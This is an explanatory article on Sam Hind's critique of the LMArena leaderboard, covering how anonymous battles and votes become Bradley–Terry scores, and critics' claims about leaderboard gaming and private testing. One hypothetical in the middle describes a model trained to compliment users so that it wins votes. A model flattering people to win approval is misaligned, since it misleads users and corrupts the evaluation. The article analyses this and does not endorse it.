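# Sam Hind's critique of LMArena: do public votes turn AI evaluation into a popularity contest?

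## What is LMArena, and who is criticising it?

LMArena is a website where the public can compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking, which AI companies advertise when their models do well. In *Gaming the Arena* (2025), Sam Hind argues that a "viral" desire to capture attention drives contests of this kind. The company behind the site, which renamed it Arena in January 2026, maintains that people using AI for their own tasks reveal how useful it is in ways that no fixed test can capture on its own.

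Most of the models the site ranks are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Developers train them on very large amounts of text, and they reply to questions in ordinary prose. The site also ranks models that make images and video, build web pages, search the web or carry out multi-step tasks. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena, the name Hind and other critics used, before taking its present name.

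### A battle from prompt to vote

The site's basic unit is the battle, a single comparison between two models. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page last updated on 20 November 2026, describes the steps. A visitor types any prompt into a chat box, such as a request for a cover letter, a piece of broken code or a riddle. The site draws two models and shows their answers without naming them. The visitor can ask the same pair follow-up questions before deciding.

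Users then vote. In *How It Works*, Arena asks them to decide which answer "best fits your needs". When LMArena introduced itself to new users in June 2025, it also let them declare a tie or say that neither answer was good enough, and told them they need not vote if they were unsure. Voters are unpaid and can vote as often as they like.

The site reveals the models' names after the visitor votes. The company hides them until then because voters might favour an answer if they knew it came from a famous laboratory. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking. The site draws two new models for each prompt, even within the same conversation. Visitors can also choose two models by name to compare, or talk to one model alone. The company collects prompts from those modes too, but nothing visitors do in them affects the ranking.

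LMArena explained in 2025 that its draw favours new models, to gather data on them quickly, and models that already do well, so that visitors see strong answers. Some models appear under codenames because their developers have not released them yet. The company has run such tests since March 2024 and tells voters that their feedback "directly influences how new AI models are developed, refined, and released".

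This procedure does not define "better". A voter may care about accuracy, clarity, tone or length, and does not have to say which. Suppose someone asks for the population of a small town and the two models give different figures. The site has no record of the correct figure, so unless the voter looks it up, they will choose the answer that seems more believable or reads more pleasantly. Many other prompts, such as a request for a birthday poem, have no correct answer, and the voter's preference is arguably what is worth measuring.

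A statistical method combines the votes into an Arena score for each model. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall list with 1,527 points, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a report on that week's rankings by the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家). IT Home cautions that the list reflects users' subjective preferences and is not an absolute test of ability.

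### Why researchers wanted an alternative to fixed tests

The older way to compare models is the static benchmark, a fixed list of questions with set answers or a set grading rule. Researchers give every model the same questions and report the share each one got right. Many of these tests are multiple-choice exams in academic subjects. Their strengths are that anyone who has the questions can rerun the test under the same conditions, and that a wrong answer loses the mark however well the model phrased it.

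One weakness is that a benchmark's questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Developers train language models on much of the text on the public internet, so this can happen once the benchmark is online. The model may then repeat answers from its training data, which raises its score without making it any better at the subject. LMSYS (2024), the research collective that created Chatbot Arena, gave this as its reason for building another evaluation when so many already existed. Its remedy was a steady supply of new prompts from real people.

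By June 2025 LMArena was reporting that around 70% of each month's prompts were fresh, and it concluded that no model could predict or plan for the prompts it would face. The figure supports only the narrower claim that a developer cannot train a model on a list of the coming questions. New prompts can still resemble old ones, and a developer who knows what kind of answer voters tend to like can prepare without knowing the questions.

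Fixed tests also become less useful when all the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, because the scores no longer separate them. This is known as saturation. It was still a problem in early 2025, when a large group of academics released a deliberately difficult exam called Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Its designers threw out any question that an AI system of the time could answer. The University of Manchester, some of whose staff contributed to the exam, reports that models which scored above 80% on conventional benchmarks got fewer than 10% of the new questions right. In less than a year, the best model's score had risen to just under 40%. A ranking by battles cannot become saturated in this way, because it has no maximum score and a model only has to beat its rivals.

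The third difficulty is that many requests to chatbots have no single right answer. If someone wants help wording a complaint to a landlord, many different replies might work, and no answer key can list them all. People can still read two drafts and say which they would rather send. *LitReview Arena (2026)*, a paper on AI systems that write literature reviews, says one of the attractions of the format is that people make relative judgements more consistently than they assign absolute scores. The paper calls LMArena's blind comparisons the "now-standard recipe" and cites a later platform, SciArena, that applies them to questions about scientific literature.

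The same paper describes the drawbacks of a live contest. Expert voters are expensive to recruit in large numbers, the mix of questions changes over time, and other researchers have trouble reproducing results. Its solution was to collect experts' preferences between pairs of reviews and freeze them in a versioned dataset that anyone can use to test a new system. This restores some of the consistency and reproducibility that the live contest lacked. It also shows that human preferences can be combined with a fixed benchmark, and that the case for using them does not depend on a permanently open public vote.

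LMArena's own position is that each model "just has to be better, in the eyes of the community". An evaluation based on community votes has no answer key to leak. Its usefulness depends on what voters notice in the time they give to an answer, and on whether their preferences match what other people need from a model.

### From student project to company

A handful of doctoral students and undergraduates started Chatbot Arena in early 2023 at the University of California, Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab. It was one of several LMSYS projects, alongside a language model called Vicuna and software for running models efficiently. The first ranking appeared that spring. In September 2024, Chatbot Arena moved to its own site, lmarena.ai. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) presented the move as a way to give a mature project more independence and secure its long-term growth.

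In the spring of 2025, the researchers formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., and took LMArena as its brand. McKay reported in *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* that the site then had a million visitors a month and that the company planned to stay neutral as it grew. The company has since raised venture capital, and in September 2025 it began selling evaluations to businesses, including the laboratories whose models it ranks.

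LMArena shortened its name to Arena on 28 January 2026, according to the date on its blog. The "LM" stood for "language model", and the site had long since added images and video. The company wrote that it wanted its brand to feel "trustworthy, precise, academic, and prestigious". Its designers chose a pillar for the logo to suggest an arena without drawing a whole coliseum. Hind's paper, which had appeared six weeks earlier, describes the site's battles as "gladiatorial-style".

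The site has grown quickly. In April 2025 the company celebrated just over 3 million votes, on more than 400 public models and in more than 300 tests of unreleased ones. In January 2026 it claimed more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. The most recent totals come from *$100M in eight months*, a post of 29 June 2026 by Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive and a co-founder. It reports more than 700 million conversations, more than 82 million votes and over 10 million visitors a month, which is roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations. People can also use the site to chat without voting, so these totals don't show how many battles end in a vote.

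### Hind and the other critics

LMArena's results matter to critics because people act on them. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, describes the rankings as widely cited in the industry and says companies frequently use them to show off their models. When Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, the model entered the rankings in first place "by a significant margin", a lead of close to 40 points according to *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model tops LMArena by close to 40 points* (Buntz, 2025).

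Using LMArena this way raises a worry known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Once people adopt a measure as a target, it stops measuring well. A developer who wants a higher place on LMArena can build a more capable model or look for other ways to win votes, and an outsider can't tell from the ranking alone which of the two happened.

Several critics have made versions of this point. Surge AI argues that the ranking "rewards superficiality over accuracy", and compares it to choosing doctors by polling internet users who have listened to each for two seconds. The two-second figure is rhetorical. Surge AI also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI developers the work of paid human raters, while LMArena relies on volunteers and has boasted that they include experts whom labelling firms could not hire. That interest is a reason to ask for Surge AI's evidence,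 though the strength of the evidence doesn't depend on the company's motive.

Another group, led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, studied more than 2 million battle records and concluded that the system favours large providers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. LMArena disputes this, The Decoder reported. The researchers' main complaint is about private testing, in which a developer enters several unreleased versions of a model under codenames before deciding which to publish. Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, knew about such previews and knew that the site's users enjoyed them, but was surprised by their scale and said the practice felt like "a classic example of gaming a leaderboard".

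Hind is a senior lecturer in digital media and culture in the University of Manchester's department of Art History and Cultural Practices. His Manchester staff profile, *Sam Hind*, describes an interest in how digital technologies move from the laboratory to the "real world", and lists technology competitions and autonomous driving among his research subjects. His first book, *Driving Decisions* (2024), examined how self-driving vehicles make sense of their surroundings. Before joining Manchester in October 2022, he was a research associate at the Media of Cooperation research centre at the University of Siegen in Germany. His doctorate, from the University of Warwick, dealt with maps and navigation.

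A scholar with that background tends to treat a public contest as a social event as well as a test. The rules of a competition affect what engineers choose to build, and companies can show its results to investors, journalists and customers. A statistician who checked only whether the scores were computed correctly could miss these effects. Still, an account of the contest's culture cannot settle the statistical questions.

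On 17 December 2025, Hind submitted *Gaming the Arena* to the computers and society section of arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal. The paper is a technography, a qualitative study of a technical system through its interface, documents and public record, and LMArena is its only case.

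## What does Hind's paper argue, and on what evidence?

Hind argues that public contests between AI models are spreading because they attract the attention AI companies need to sell their products. He calls this spread "arena-ization" in the abstract of *Gaming the Arena*. His case study of LMArena provides good evidence of how the platform presents itself and its results, but much weaker evidence of what happens inside the companies that build the models.

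Hind's worry is about attention, and it would apply even if every voter chose well, because a company could still plan its models and announcements around the publicity that a high rank brings. This differs a little from calling LMArena a popularity contest, a phrase Hind does not use in the abstract, because the problem with a popularity contest is that voters choose what they like over what is good. The abstract describes a practice among developers in general and names no AI company. Google's promotion of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rank can therefore serve as a test case for the argument, but Hind does not accuse Google of anything in the abstract.

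### From industry's dominance to arena gaming

The argument has six steps:

1. Companies, rather than universities, increasingly shape innovation in AI.
2. New models appear almost daily, and the AI community wants independent ways to compare them.
3. Arenas offer such a comparison through head-to-head battles, and the format spreads.
4. A "viral" desire to capture attention, inside and outside the AI community, powers the spread.
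5. Companies need that attention to scale up their products and sell them.
6. Developers engage in "arena gaming", through which they hope to capture it.

Other researchers have documented industry's dominance. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a study of changing norms in AI research, attributes it to companies' money, computing power and access to large private datasets. The study cites a finding that 70% of new PhDs in the field go straight into industry, and others suggesting that AI research has narrowed to fewer tasks and methods, especially where companies take part. An online summary of Hind's paper by OwnYourAI, a firm that sells AI consulting, puts industry's share of top AI models at 11% in 2010 and 96% in 2021. If companies sell nearly every leading model, outsiders have good reason to want a comparison from someone without a model of their own.

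The weaknesses of fixed tests, such as leaked questions and the lack of answer keys for open-ended requests, do more than the pace of model releases to explain why the leaderboard came to rely on votes. Frequent releases create demand for an up-to-date leaderboard, but it could just as well report test results. Researchers can run a fixed test on a new model in an afternoon, whereas an arena has to wait for enough people to vote.

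Those weaknesses also suggest an alternative to Hind's explanation. Perhaps arenas spread because they measure something useful that other tests miss, and the publicity is a side effect. The two explanations are compatible to some extent, since the students who built Chatbot Arena may have wanted a better test while the companies that later adopted it wanted publicity. If attention matters most, companies would advertise their high ranks, keep quiet about the others, and show little interest in votes the public never sees, whereas companies that mainly value the measurement would want the votes even without a public ranking.

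LMArena sells evaluations to laboratories, which is some evidence that laboratories want information as well as publicity. But they might use that information to prepare for the public ranking, so the sales do not show which motive is stronger.

"Viral" usually describes a post or video that spreads because viewers pass it on, and a ranking could spread in a similar way. A company announces that its new model is in first place, the press reports it, and readers visit the site to try the model. Some of them vote. The extra votes make the ranking look more authoritative, which gives the next company more reason to advertise its place. Each step is plausible, but showing that one leads to the next would require data on visits and votes around major launches.

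"Gaming" usually implies cheating, or at least exploiting the rules, but Hind's abstract describes arena gaming more loosely, as a phenomenon "through which model developers hope to capture attention". By that description, a company could be gaming the arena simply by entering for the publicity, however good its model was.

Secondary accounts of the paper use a stricter definition. OwnYourAI's summary describes developers optimising models "solely to dominate leaderboards rather than for real-world utility". Quantum Zeitgeist's *Arenas Enable Independent AI Model Evaluation, Benchmarking Innovation in Large Language Models* similarly describes developers putting contest performance ahead of practical use. Both texts appear to be machine-written, and it would be unfair to hold Hind to their wording.

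The evidence the argument needs depends on which definition it uses. Suppose a developer notices that voters prefer replies that answer the question in the first sentence, and trains its next model to write that way. The model wins more battles, and its users are probably better off. Another developer trains its model to compliment users, which wins just as many extra battles but helps no one. Both developers are pursuing attention, so both fit the looser definition, but only the second clearly fits the stricter one. Press releases can show that a company sought attention, but not which of these methods it used.

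### The ideas behind the argument

Hind places his paper among work in media studies, computer science, and science and technology studies, which examines research and engineering as social activities. OwnYourAI's summary begins with arguments about the "competitive epistemologies" of AI, a phrase from Orr and Kang's *AI as a Sport* (2024). Roughly, a field has a competitive epistemology when it decides what it knows by holding contests. In such a field, saying that a program reads handwriting well comes to mean that it beat the others on a shared test.

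Orr and Kang criticise the confidence that researchers place in benchmark datasets. People assemble these datasets through fairly arbitrary choices, and the datasets can fall well short of the tasks they are supposed to represent, yet researchers treat scores on them as true measures of ability. Orr and Kang use three episodes to explain how this came to seem natural. In the 1960s, researchers began to share a dataset of characters that Highleyman had made for testing machines that read text, and a community formed around it. In the 1980s, a state-led programme called the Common Task Framework gave standard datasets official standing as indicators of technical progress. Later, Netflix offered the $1 million Netflix Prize for a program that could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. Orr and Kang argue that the prize made benchmarking still more of a competitive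 goal for machine-learning researchers.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to LMArena, because it has no fixed dataset and visitors write the questions. But the mix of prompts is arbitrary in another way, since it depends on who happens to visit and what they feel like typing. People also still treat the result of a contest as a measure of general ability.

Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, also starts from the Common Task Framework but dates it differently, drawing on the linguist Mark Liberman, who described its conventions as emerging in the 1970s. Under these conventions, researchers agree on a prediction task and publish data for it, then score each program on held-back test data so that nobody can win by memorising the answers. Besides the validity of such tests, Campolo examines how constant testing affects a research community's sense of time, which the paper calls "presentist",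 meaning fixed on the present.

The "state of the art" is whatever result is best today. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) borrows Campolo's idea that declaring it is performative, meaning that the declaration changes the situation it describes. Once a company announces a record, other researchers know what they have to beat and plan their work accordingly. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of how computer scientists use rankings of language models, summarises Campolo's concern that measuring themselves against the current record so often may lead researchers to pursue small improvements and neglect riskier work that takes longer to produce results.

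An arena seems well suited to this kind of culture. A model's rank depends on its rivals, so a company can drop from first to second even if its model hasn't changed. The only way to stay first is to keep releasing models that voters like better.

Most of what Orr, Kang and Campolo describe is older than arenas, however, which creates a difficulty for Hind. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which traces AI research from 1956 to 2021, finds that benchmarking already defined progress as record accuracy on commercial tasks. Companies also use fixed tests for publicity. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* examined highlighted benchmarks and found that many of their creators give little weight to whether a test measures what it is supposed to. They present results as signs of progress towards artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a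 person's, while testing mostly science and mathematics. The paper concludes that such benchmarks serve as "flexible narrative devices" for positioning products in the market.

If fixed tests are already used to attract attention, then arenas are not unique in this. LMArena adds public participation. Few people outside AI research would watch a model take a multiple-choice exam, but millions have compared two chatbots. The most distinctive part of Hind's argument concerns this audience.

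There is also a good case that competition helps. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they worked when they should not have. Its main example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Throughout the 2010s, researchers competed to build programs that could name what was in the pictures. Despite intense pressure to win, the benchmark supported real improvements for nearly a decade.

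So fierce competition is not evidence that a contest's results are worthless. It matters how competitors earn points. On ImageNet, a program scored only by giving the label in the answer key, so its manner made no difference. LMArena has no answer key, so an agreeable manner might help a model win. Finding out whether it does, and by how much, requires evidence about voters, which the history of benchmarks doesn't provide.

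### Five themes, and what they look like at LMArena

According to its abstract, Hind's paper considers five themes central to arena-ization. OwnYourAI's summary lists them as the critique of benchmarks, the limits of expertise, the scaling of scoring, the search for users' attention and participation, and model battling. These are only headings, but LMArena's history and its own publicity give a fair idea of what each covers.

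LMArena's founding argument was the critique of benchmarks. Besides leaked questions and saturated scores, critics object that a benchmark reduces everything a model can do to one number. *The Trust Paradox* cites Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, who argue that rankings on a single metric can be poor guides to the different things researchers care about. One researcher may want a cheap model that can sort thousands of emails, while another wants the most accurate answer to a rare question and will pay for it. LMArena's overall list has the same problem because it gives each model a single score. The company also publishes separate lists; Quantum Zeitgeist counts 19 categories for text alone, including mathematics, creative writing and several languages. These lists help readers with a particular use in mind more than readers who see only a headline about first place.

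Experts are scarce and expensive, and they may not know what ordinary people want from a chatbot. LMArena argues on this basis that everyone should be able to contribute to AI progress, since preferences are "subjective, diverse, and complex". This is persuasive for requests like a birthday poem. Opening the vote to everyone also solves the shortage of judges, but a voter who asks a factual question may not know enough to judge the answers.

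OwnYourAI's timeline gives some idea of how voting grew. It lists 4,700 votes at the launch of Chatbot Arena on 3 May 2023, and 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, which is fewer than three votes per user. By October 2025 it lists about 4.2 million votes on text and more than 17 million on images. The growth is real, although the entries for 1 March 2024 (800,000 votes) and 29 March 2024 (500,000) cannot be running totals of the same thing. The low number of votes per user in the early period suggests that the growth came more from a steady supply of new users than from a core of devoted judges.

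The timeline also includes two attempts to get scores without asking more people. In June 2023 the project's researchers released a paper on using a language model as the judge. In May 2024 they launched a competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science contests, with a first prize of $25,000 for predicting which answers people would prefer. Automatic judges can score far more answers than people can, but they can also help developers game the arena. A developer with a program that predicts votes well can run it on a new model's answers before release, then train the model to produce more of the answers the program scores highly.

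LMArena depends on newcomers and has to keep attracting them. It used the slogan "Prompt. Vote. Advance AI." and invited people to join a global community shaping AI through collective feedback. In return, it offered them an open space to try the best models. This appeal mixes public service with promotion, and the two are hard to separate. More visitors mean more data and perhaps a fairer sample of opinion, but also a bigger audience for the companies whose models appear on the site. LMArena believes human preferences are essential to building better AI, and if so, seeking a large public is part of doing the evaluation properly.

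The last theme, model battling, is the site's format. LMArena describes the site as "designed like a tournament". In OwnYourAI's summary, the developers are managers, the models are players, the voters are referees and LMArena is the administrator. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but voters differ from referees. A football referee applies rules that both teams know in advance, and can be wrong about whether the ball crossed the line. LMArena's voters have no such rules, and they set the task themselves. They are closer to a talent show audience, which can't be wrong about which act it preferred.

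The comparison with sport also shows where conflicts of interest might arise. A league looks less neutral when its administrator sells services to the clubs, as LMArena now does to AI developers, or lets some clubs try out more players in private. Fixed tests have had similar problems. OwnYourAI's summary cites FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI helped to fund without disclosing it at first. An evaluator's independence therefore doesn't depend only on whether it uses public votes or fixed tests.

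### What a technography can show

Hind's method suits several of these themes. A researcher can examine the interface to establish what voters know about the two answers when they choose. Blog posts and announcements show how LMArena describes its purpose and how that description changes as it turns from a student project into a business.

The argument is more limited when it moves from the platform to the people who use it. An interface can make it easy to vote on tone without checking the facts, but finding out how often people do so requires studying their votes, ideally alongside independent checks of the answers. Similarly, a company's announcement shows that it wanted its rank to be noticed, but its engineers may have built the model for other reasons, and its marketing department may have looked for a flattering number afterwards.

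In 2025 LMArena told users in its publicity, "Your preferences have already changed how models are trained". The statement is useful to Hind because in it the organisation he is studying concedes that the ranking influences development. LMArena also had an incentive to say so, since people are more likely to vote if they think their votes matter. A technographer can reliably report that LMArena promotes itself as an influence on training, but the statement doesn't show whether that influence is as large as the company suggests, or whether it is good for users.

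*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* uses a wider set of methods on a comparable problem, how benchmarking came to dominate AI. It combines interviews with key figures, archival material and computational analysis. Interviews let researchers ask people why they made their choices, and the other sources help to check their memories. A similar study of arenas might interview the engineers who decide what a model should sound like, though companies may not agree to that. Outsiders could still compare successive versions of a model on the same prompts to see whether its style moved towards what voters reward, but they would have to rule out other causes, such as feedback from the company's own customers.

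Hind's word "arena-ization" suggests a change across the whole field, but the paper also relies on a single case for this claim. LMArena is a sensible choice, since *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the "go-to leaderboard" for ranking the most capable systems. A close study of it can show how one arena works, but not how widely other evaluators have adopted the format. Platforms such as SciArena suggest that some have, but finding out whether the balance has shifted would require counting arenas against other kinds of test over several years.

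### The claims that need other evidence

The looser version of Hind's thesis, that developers enter arenas hoping for attention, needs only evidence that they promote their results and care about them. The stronger version, that the pursuit of attention distorts AI development, needs four things to be true: votes at least sometimes reward appeal over quality, developers can raise a model's rank without making it correspondingly better, laboratories value high ranks enough to promote them, and models change as a result.

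The claim about votes is easy to overstate, because appeal is often part of quality. A clear, friendly explanation is better than a muddled one with the same content. Votes do damage when people prefer the worse answer because of how it looks or sounds. Researchers can look for such cases by showing voters answers that the researchers have already checked for accuracy, or by estimating how much length and formatting raise a model's chance of winning. If voters choose the more accurate answer whenever accuracy matters, even a company that focused entirely on winning votes would benefit its users.

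A ranking could be open to gaming even if every voter had excellent judgement. *The Trust Paradox* cites work showing that people can manipulate arena rankings by rigging votes. Singh and colleagues, the group led by researchers at Cohere, see private testing as another route. LMArena's *Our Response* maintains that any score gain large enough to matter has to come from a substantial improvement in the model. This is a factual disagreement that experiments and statistics can do a lot to resolve. Companies' motive to cheat is not enough to settle it in Hind's favour.

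Promotion is the easiest of the four to check, because companies do it in public, as Google did when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro. A fair test would also look at launches where companies had a high rank but didn't mention it, and at how prominently they reported other results. If every announcement lists a dozen benchmarks and gives LMArena one line, the ranking may influence developers less than its fame suggests.

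The claim that models change as a result is the hardest to establish, and the stronger conclusion depends on it most. Meta provides the clearest known case of a developer tuning for the ranking. As The Decoder reported, the company acknowledged deploying a Llama 4 chatbot that it had optimised for LMArena, and the ordinary version did significantly worse when Meta submitted it. Meta evidently thought the ranking important enough to build a special version for it. But this doesn't show that Meta changed the model everybody else receives, and the ordinary version's poor result suggests that it lacked the same changes.

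## How do votes become a ranking, and what does first place mean?

LMArena ranks models by estimated score, and the top scores are so close that the first-place model may win barely more than half its battles against the runner-up. According to IT Home (IT之家), two Google models led the text list in the week of 9 to 15 November 2026: Gemini 4 Carbon with 1,526 points and Gemini 4 Argon with 1,522. A 4-point gap corresponds to an expected win rate of about 50.6% for the higher-scoring model.

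### From votes to scores

LMArena could simply rank models by the share of battles they win, but that would punish a model that happened to face strong opponents. It uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a statistical method that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues' *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the academic paper on the platform, lists it among the site's statistical techniques. The method gives each competitor a single number for its strength. It assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two competitors' numbers. On LMArena's scale, the chance that model i beats model j is

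P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

where Ri and Rj are the two Arena scores. When the scores are equal, the exponent is zero and each model has a 50% chance. A 100-point lead gives the stronger model a 64% chance, a 200-point lead 76% and a 400-point lead 91%.

LMArena estimates the scores from the votes. Its software starts with a trial set of scores and uses the formula to calculate how probable each recorded vote would be if those scores were right. It then adjusts the scores until the recorded votes, taken together, are as probable as possible. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. In symbols, the software maximises the sum of log P(winner beats loser) over all battles.

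Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 battles, and B beats model C in 60 of 100. A 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 70.4 points, so the fit puts A that far above B, and B that far above C. Voters have never compared A with C, but the total gap of about 141 points implies that A would win 69% of the time. LMArena can therefore rank hundreds of models without collecting many votes on every possible pair.

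Now suppose A and C do meet 100 times and win 50 each. No set of three scores can reproduce all these results. The best compromise puts A about 23 points above B and B about 23 above C, which implies that A beats B 53% of the time, although it won 60%. Real models can produce results like these, for instance if C does well at what A does poorly, but a single score per model averages out such patterns.

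Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 100 points to every model's score would leave all the predictions unchanged. LMArena therefore has to fix the scale, which it did by assigning a score of 1,114 to an older model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call the multiplication by 400 and the addition of 1,000 "purely cosmetic", since they are meant to put the scores in the range familiar from chess.

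A score of 1,527 therefore has no meaning by itself, and scores from different lists cannot be compared. In the last week of November, Carbon was 25 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the text list, but Fable 5.2, at a slightly different setting, was 53 points ahead of Carbon on the list for building web pages.

The original Bradley–Terry model allows only wins and losses, so ties need separate treatment. LMArena counts each decisive vote as two wins for the preferred model and each tie as one win for each side, as Huang and colleagues describe. If A wins 40 battles, B wins 30 and 30 are ties, A has 110 of the 200 wins, or 55%, which corresponds to a lead of 35 points. Dropping the ties, which LMArena has also suggested, would give A 40 of 70 battles, or 57%, and a lead of 50 points. The win rates in this section follow LMArena's convention of counting a tie as half a win.

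### Why LMArena stopped updating scores vote by vote

LMArena originally used a different procedure, the Elo rating system from chess. Its launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked models on votes from 24 April to 1 May 2023 and put Vicuna-13B, LMSYS's own model, in first place with 1,169 points.

Elo uses the same formula for the chance of winning but changes the ratings after every game:

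new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how much the rating changes. A model gains little by beating a lower-rated opponent, because the ratings already implied that it would probably win, but it gains a lot by beating a higher-rated one.

Elo ratings depend on the order of the battles. Suppose models A and B both start on 1,000, with K set at 32. If A wins the first battle, it rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. If B wins the second, A loses 17.5 points because it was the slight favourite, and finishes on 998.5 to B's 1,001.5. If B had won first and A second, A would have finished ahead. Each model has one win in either case, so a Bradley–Terry fit would give them equal scores. In *Blog posts*, the blogger bryanyzhu recalls a demonstration from Chatbot Arena in which replaying the real battles in reverse order changed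 the ratings substantially.

Giving more weight to recent games makes sense in chess, where players improve and decline. A particular version of a language model usually stays the same after its release, so an old vote is about as informative as a new one. Angelopoulos and colleagues say that the running score never settles, which they describe as both a benefit and a drawback. The score can follow a change, but it also keeps moving when nothing has changed.

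In December 2023, with more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models, LMSYS switched to fitting the ratings to all the votes at once. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a later post with the same main title, announced the change and reported much more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals. IT Home's weekly reports still label the scores "ELO", after the chess method that LMSYS replaced.

### What a few points are worth

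Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 24th in mid-November with 1,485 points, 41 behind Carbon. The formula gives Carbon a win rate of about 56% against it, so someone who compared the two on 100 prompts would still expect to prefer Kimi about 44 times. A 100-point lead would mean a 64% win rate, but fewer than 50 points separated first place from 28th.

A model's rank can change a good deal when its score hardly moves. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1,485 points in mid-November, 1,482 a week later and 1,483 the week after. Its rank went from 24th to 29th and back to 27th. A reader who followed only the ranks might think something had happened to the model.

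A win rate also doesn't show how much better the winning answers were. Carbon could reach 56% by giving clearly better answers to 12 of every 100 prompts and splitting the votes evenly on the other 88, where its answers were equally appealing. It could also reach 56% by being slightly more appealing on every prompt. The first advantage might matter a great deal to a user whose work resembles those 12 prompts, while hardly anyone would notice the second. LMArena's votes can't distinguish these cases because voters can't record how strong their preference is. Huang and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are, and point out that the existing method could easily use those confidence ratings to weight the votes.

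### Margins of error and the meaning of a tie

LMArena publishes a 95% confidence interval with each score, because another batch of voters with other prompts would have produced slightly different scores. If LMArena repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score that an unlimited number of such votes would produce. More votes make an interval narrower, but halving the margin generally takes about four times as many.

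The table below uses the newest list, for 23 to 29 November 2026. The scores, margins and vote counts are from IT Home's report, and the last column applies the formula to them.

| Place | Model | Score | 95% interval | Votes | Carbon's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | 1,517–1,537 | 4,255 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 1,515–1,525 | 28,856 | 51.0% |
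| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 | 1,504–1,520 | 5,611 | 52.2% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1,512 | 1,506–1,518 | 17,102 | 52.2% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 1,501–1,513 | 18,959 | 52.9% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 | 1,497–1,505 | 64,030 | 53.7% |
| 27 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,483 | 1,475–1,491 | 7,378 | 56.3% |

Carbon's interval overlaps with those of the three models below it. If the errors in two scores are roughly independent, Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon has a margin of about 11 points either way. Carbon's true win rate against Argon could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 49.4% to 52.6%, which means Argon could be slightly better. Carbon's lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro is clearer, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's whole interval lies well below Carbon's.

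LMArena would need about 29,000 direct battles between the two models to tell a 50.6% win rate from an even split at the usual level of statistical confidence. For a 56% win rate, it would need about 280. Carbon had only 4,255 votes against all its opponents combined, down from 4,273 in mid-November and the 4,262 that IT Home reported a week later. LMArena had apparently stopped collecting votes on Carbon and may have filtered out a few it already had. Carbon's margin stayed at 10 points throughout.

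Until late 2025, LMArena's ranking method let models share a place. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own. By that rule, Carbon, Argon, Neon and Muse Wonder would all have tied for first in the last week of November.

In November 2025, LMArena changed the display to show a "raw rank", which follows the order of the scores, and a "rank spread", which gives the best and worst places a model could plausibly hold. LMArena calculates the best place as before. For the worst, it counts the other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of the model's own interval, and adds one. With the rounded figures for late November, this method places Carbon between first and fourth and Muse Wonder between first and eighth.

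The announcement defines two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can happen even when their intervals don't. Claude Opus 5.5 could rank as high as third and Carbon as low as fourth, so the two count as tied, even though Carbon's interval lies entirely above Opus 5.5's. Scores and intervals are a better way to compare two particular models.

LMArena said the change made the ranking easier to interpret and more accurate about uncertainty, and the spread does convey more than a shared rank did. But the raw rank always puts exactly one model first. A company whose model leads by a point or two can now report first place without mentioning a tie, which is useful if, as Hind argues, companies enter arenas to attract attention.

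Arena wrote in a July 2026 post on automatic scoring that models within 5 points of each other are "statistically indistinguishable" in live voting. The top two models in mid-November were within that margin.

The intervals also leave out some uncertainty. They account for chance in which votes came in, assuming that the votes are independent draws from one population. Huang and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails, since one person may vote many times and similar people tend to bring similar prompts. The intervals also can't correct for voters whose tastes differ from those of a model's eventual users, or for a developer that privately tested several versions and published only the one that scored best.

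### How LMArena prepares and publishes the ranking

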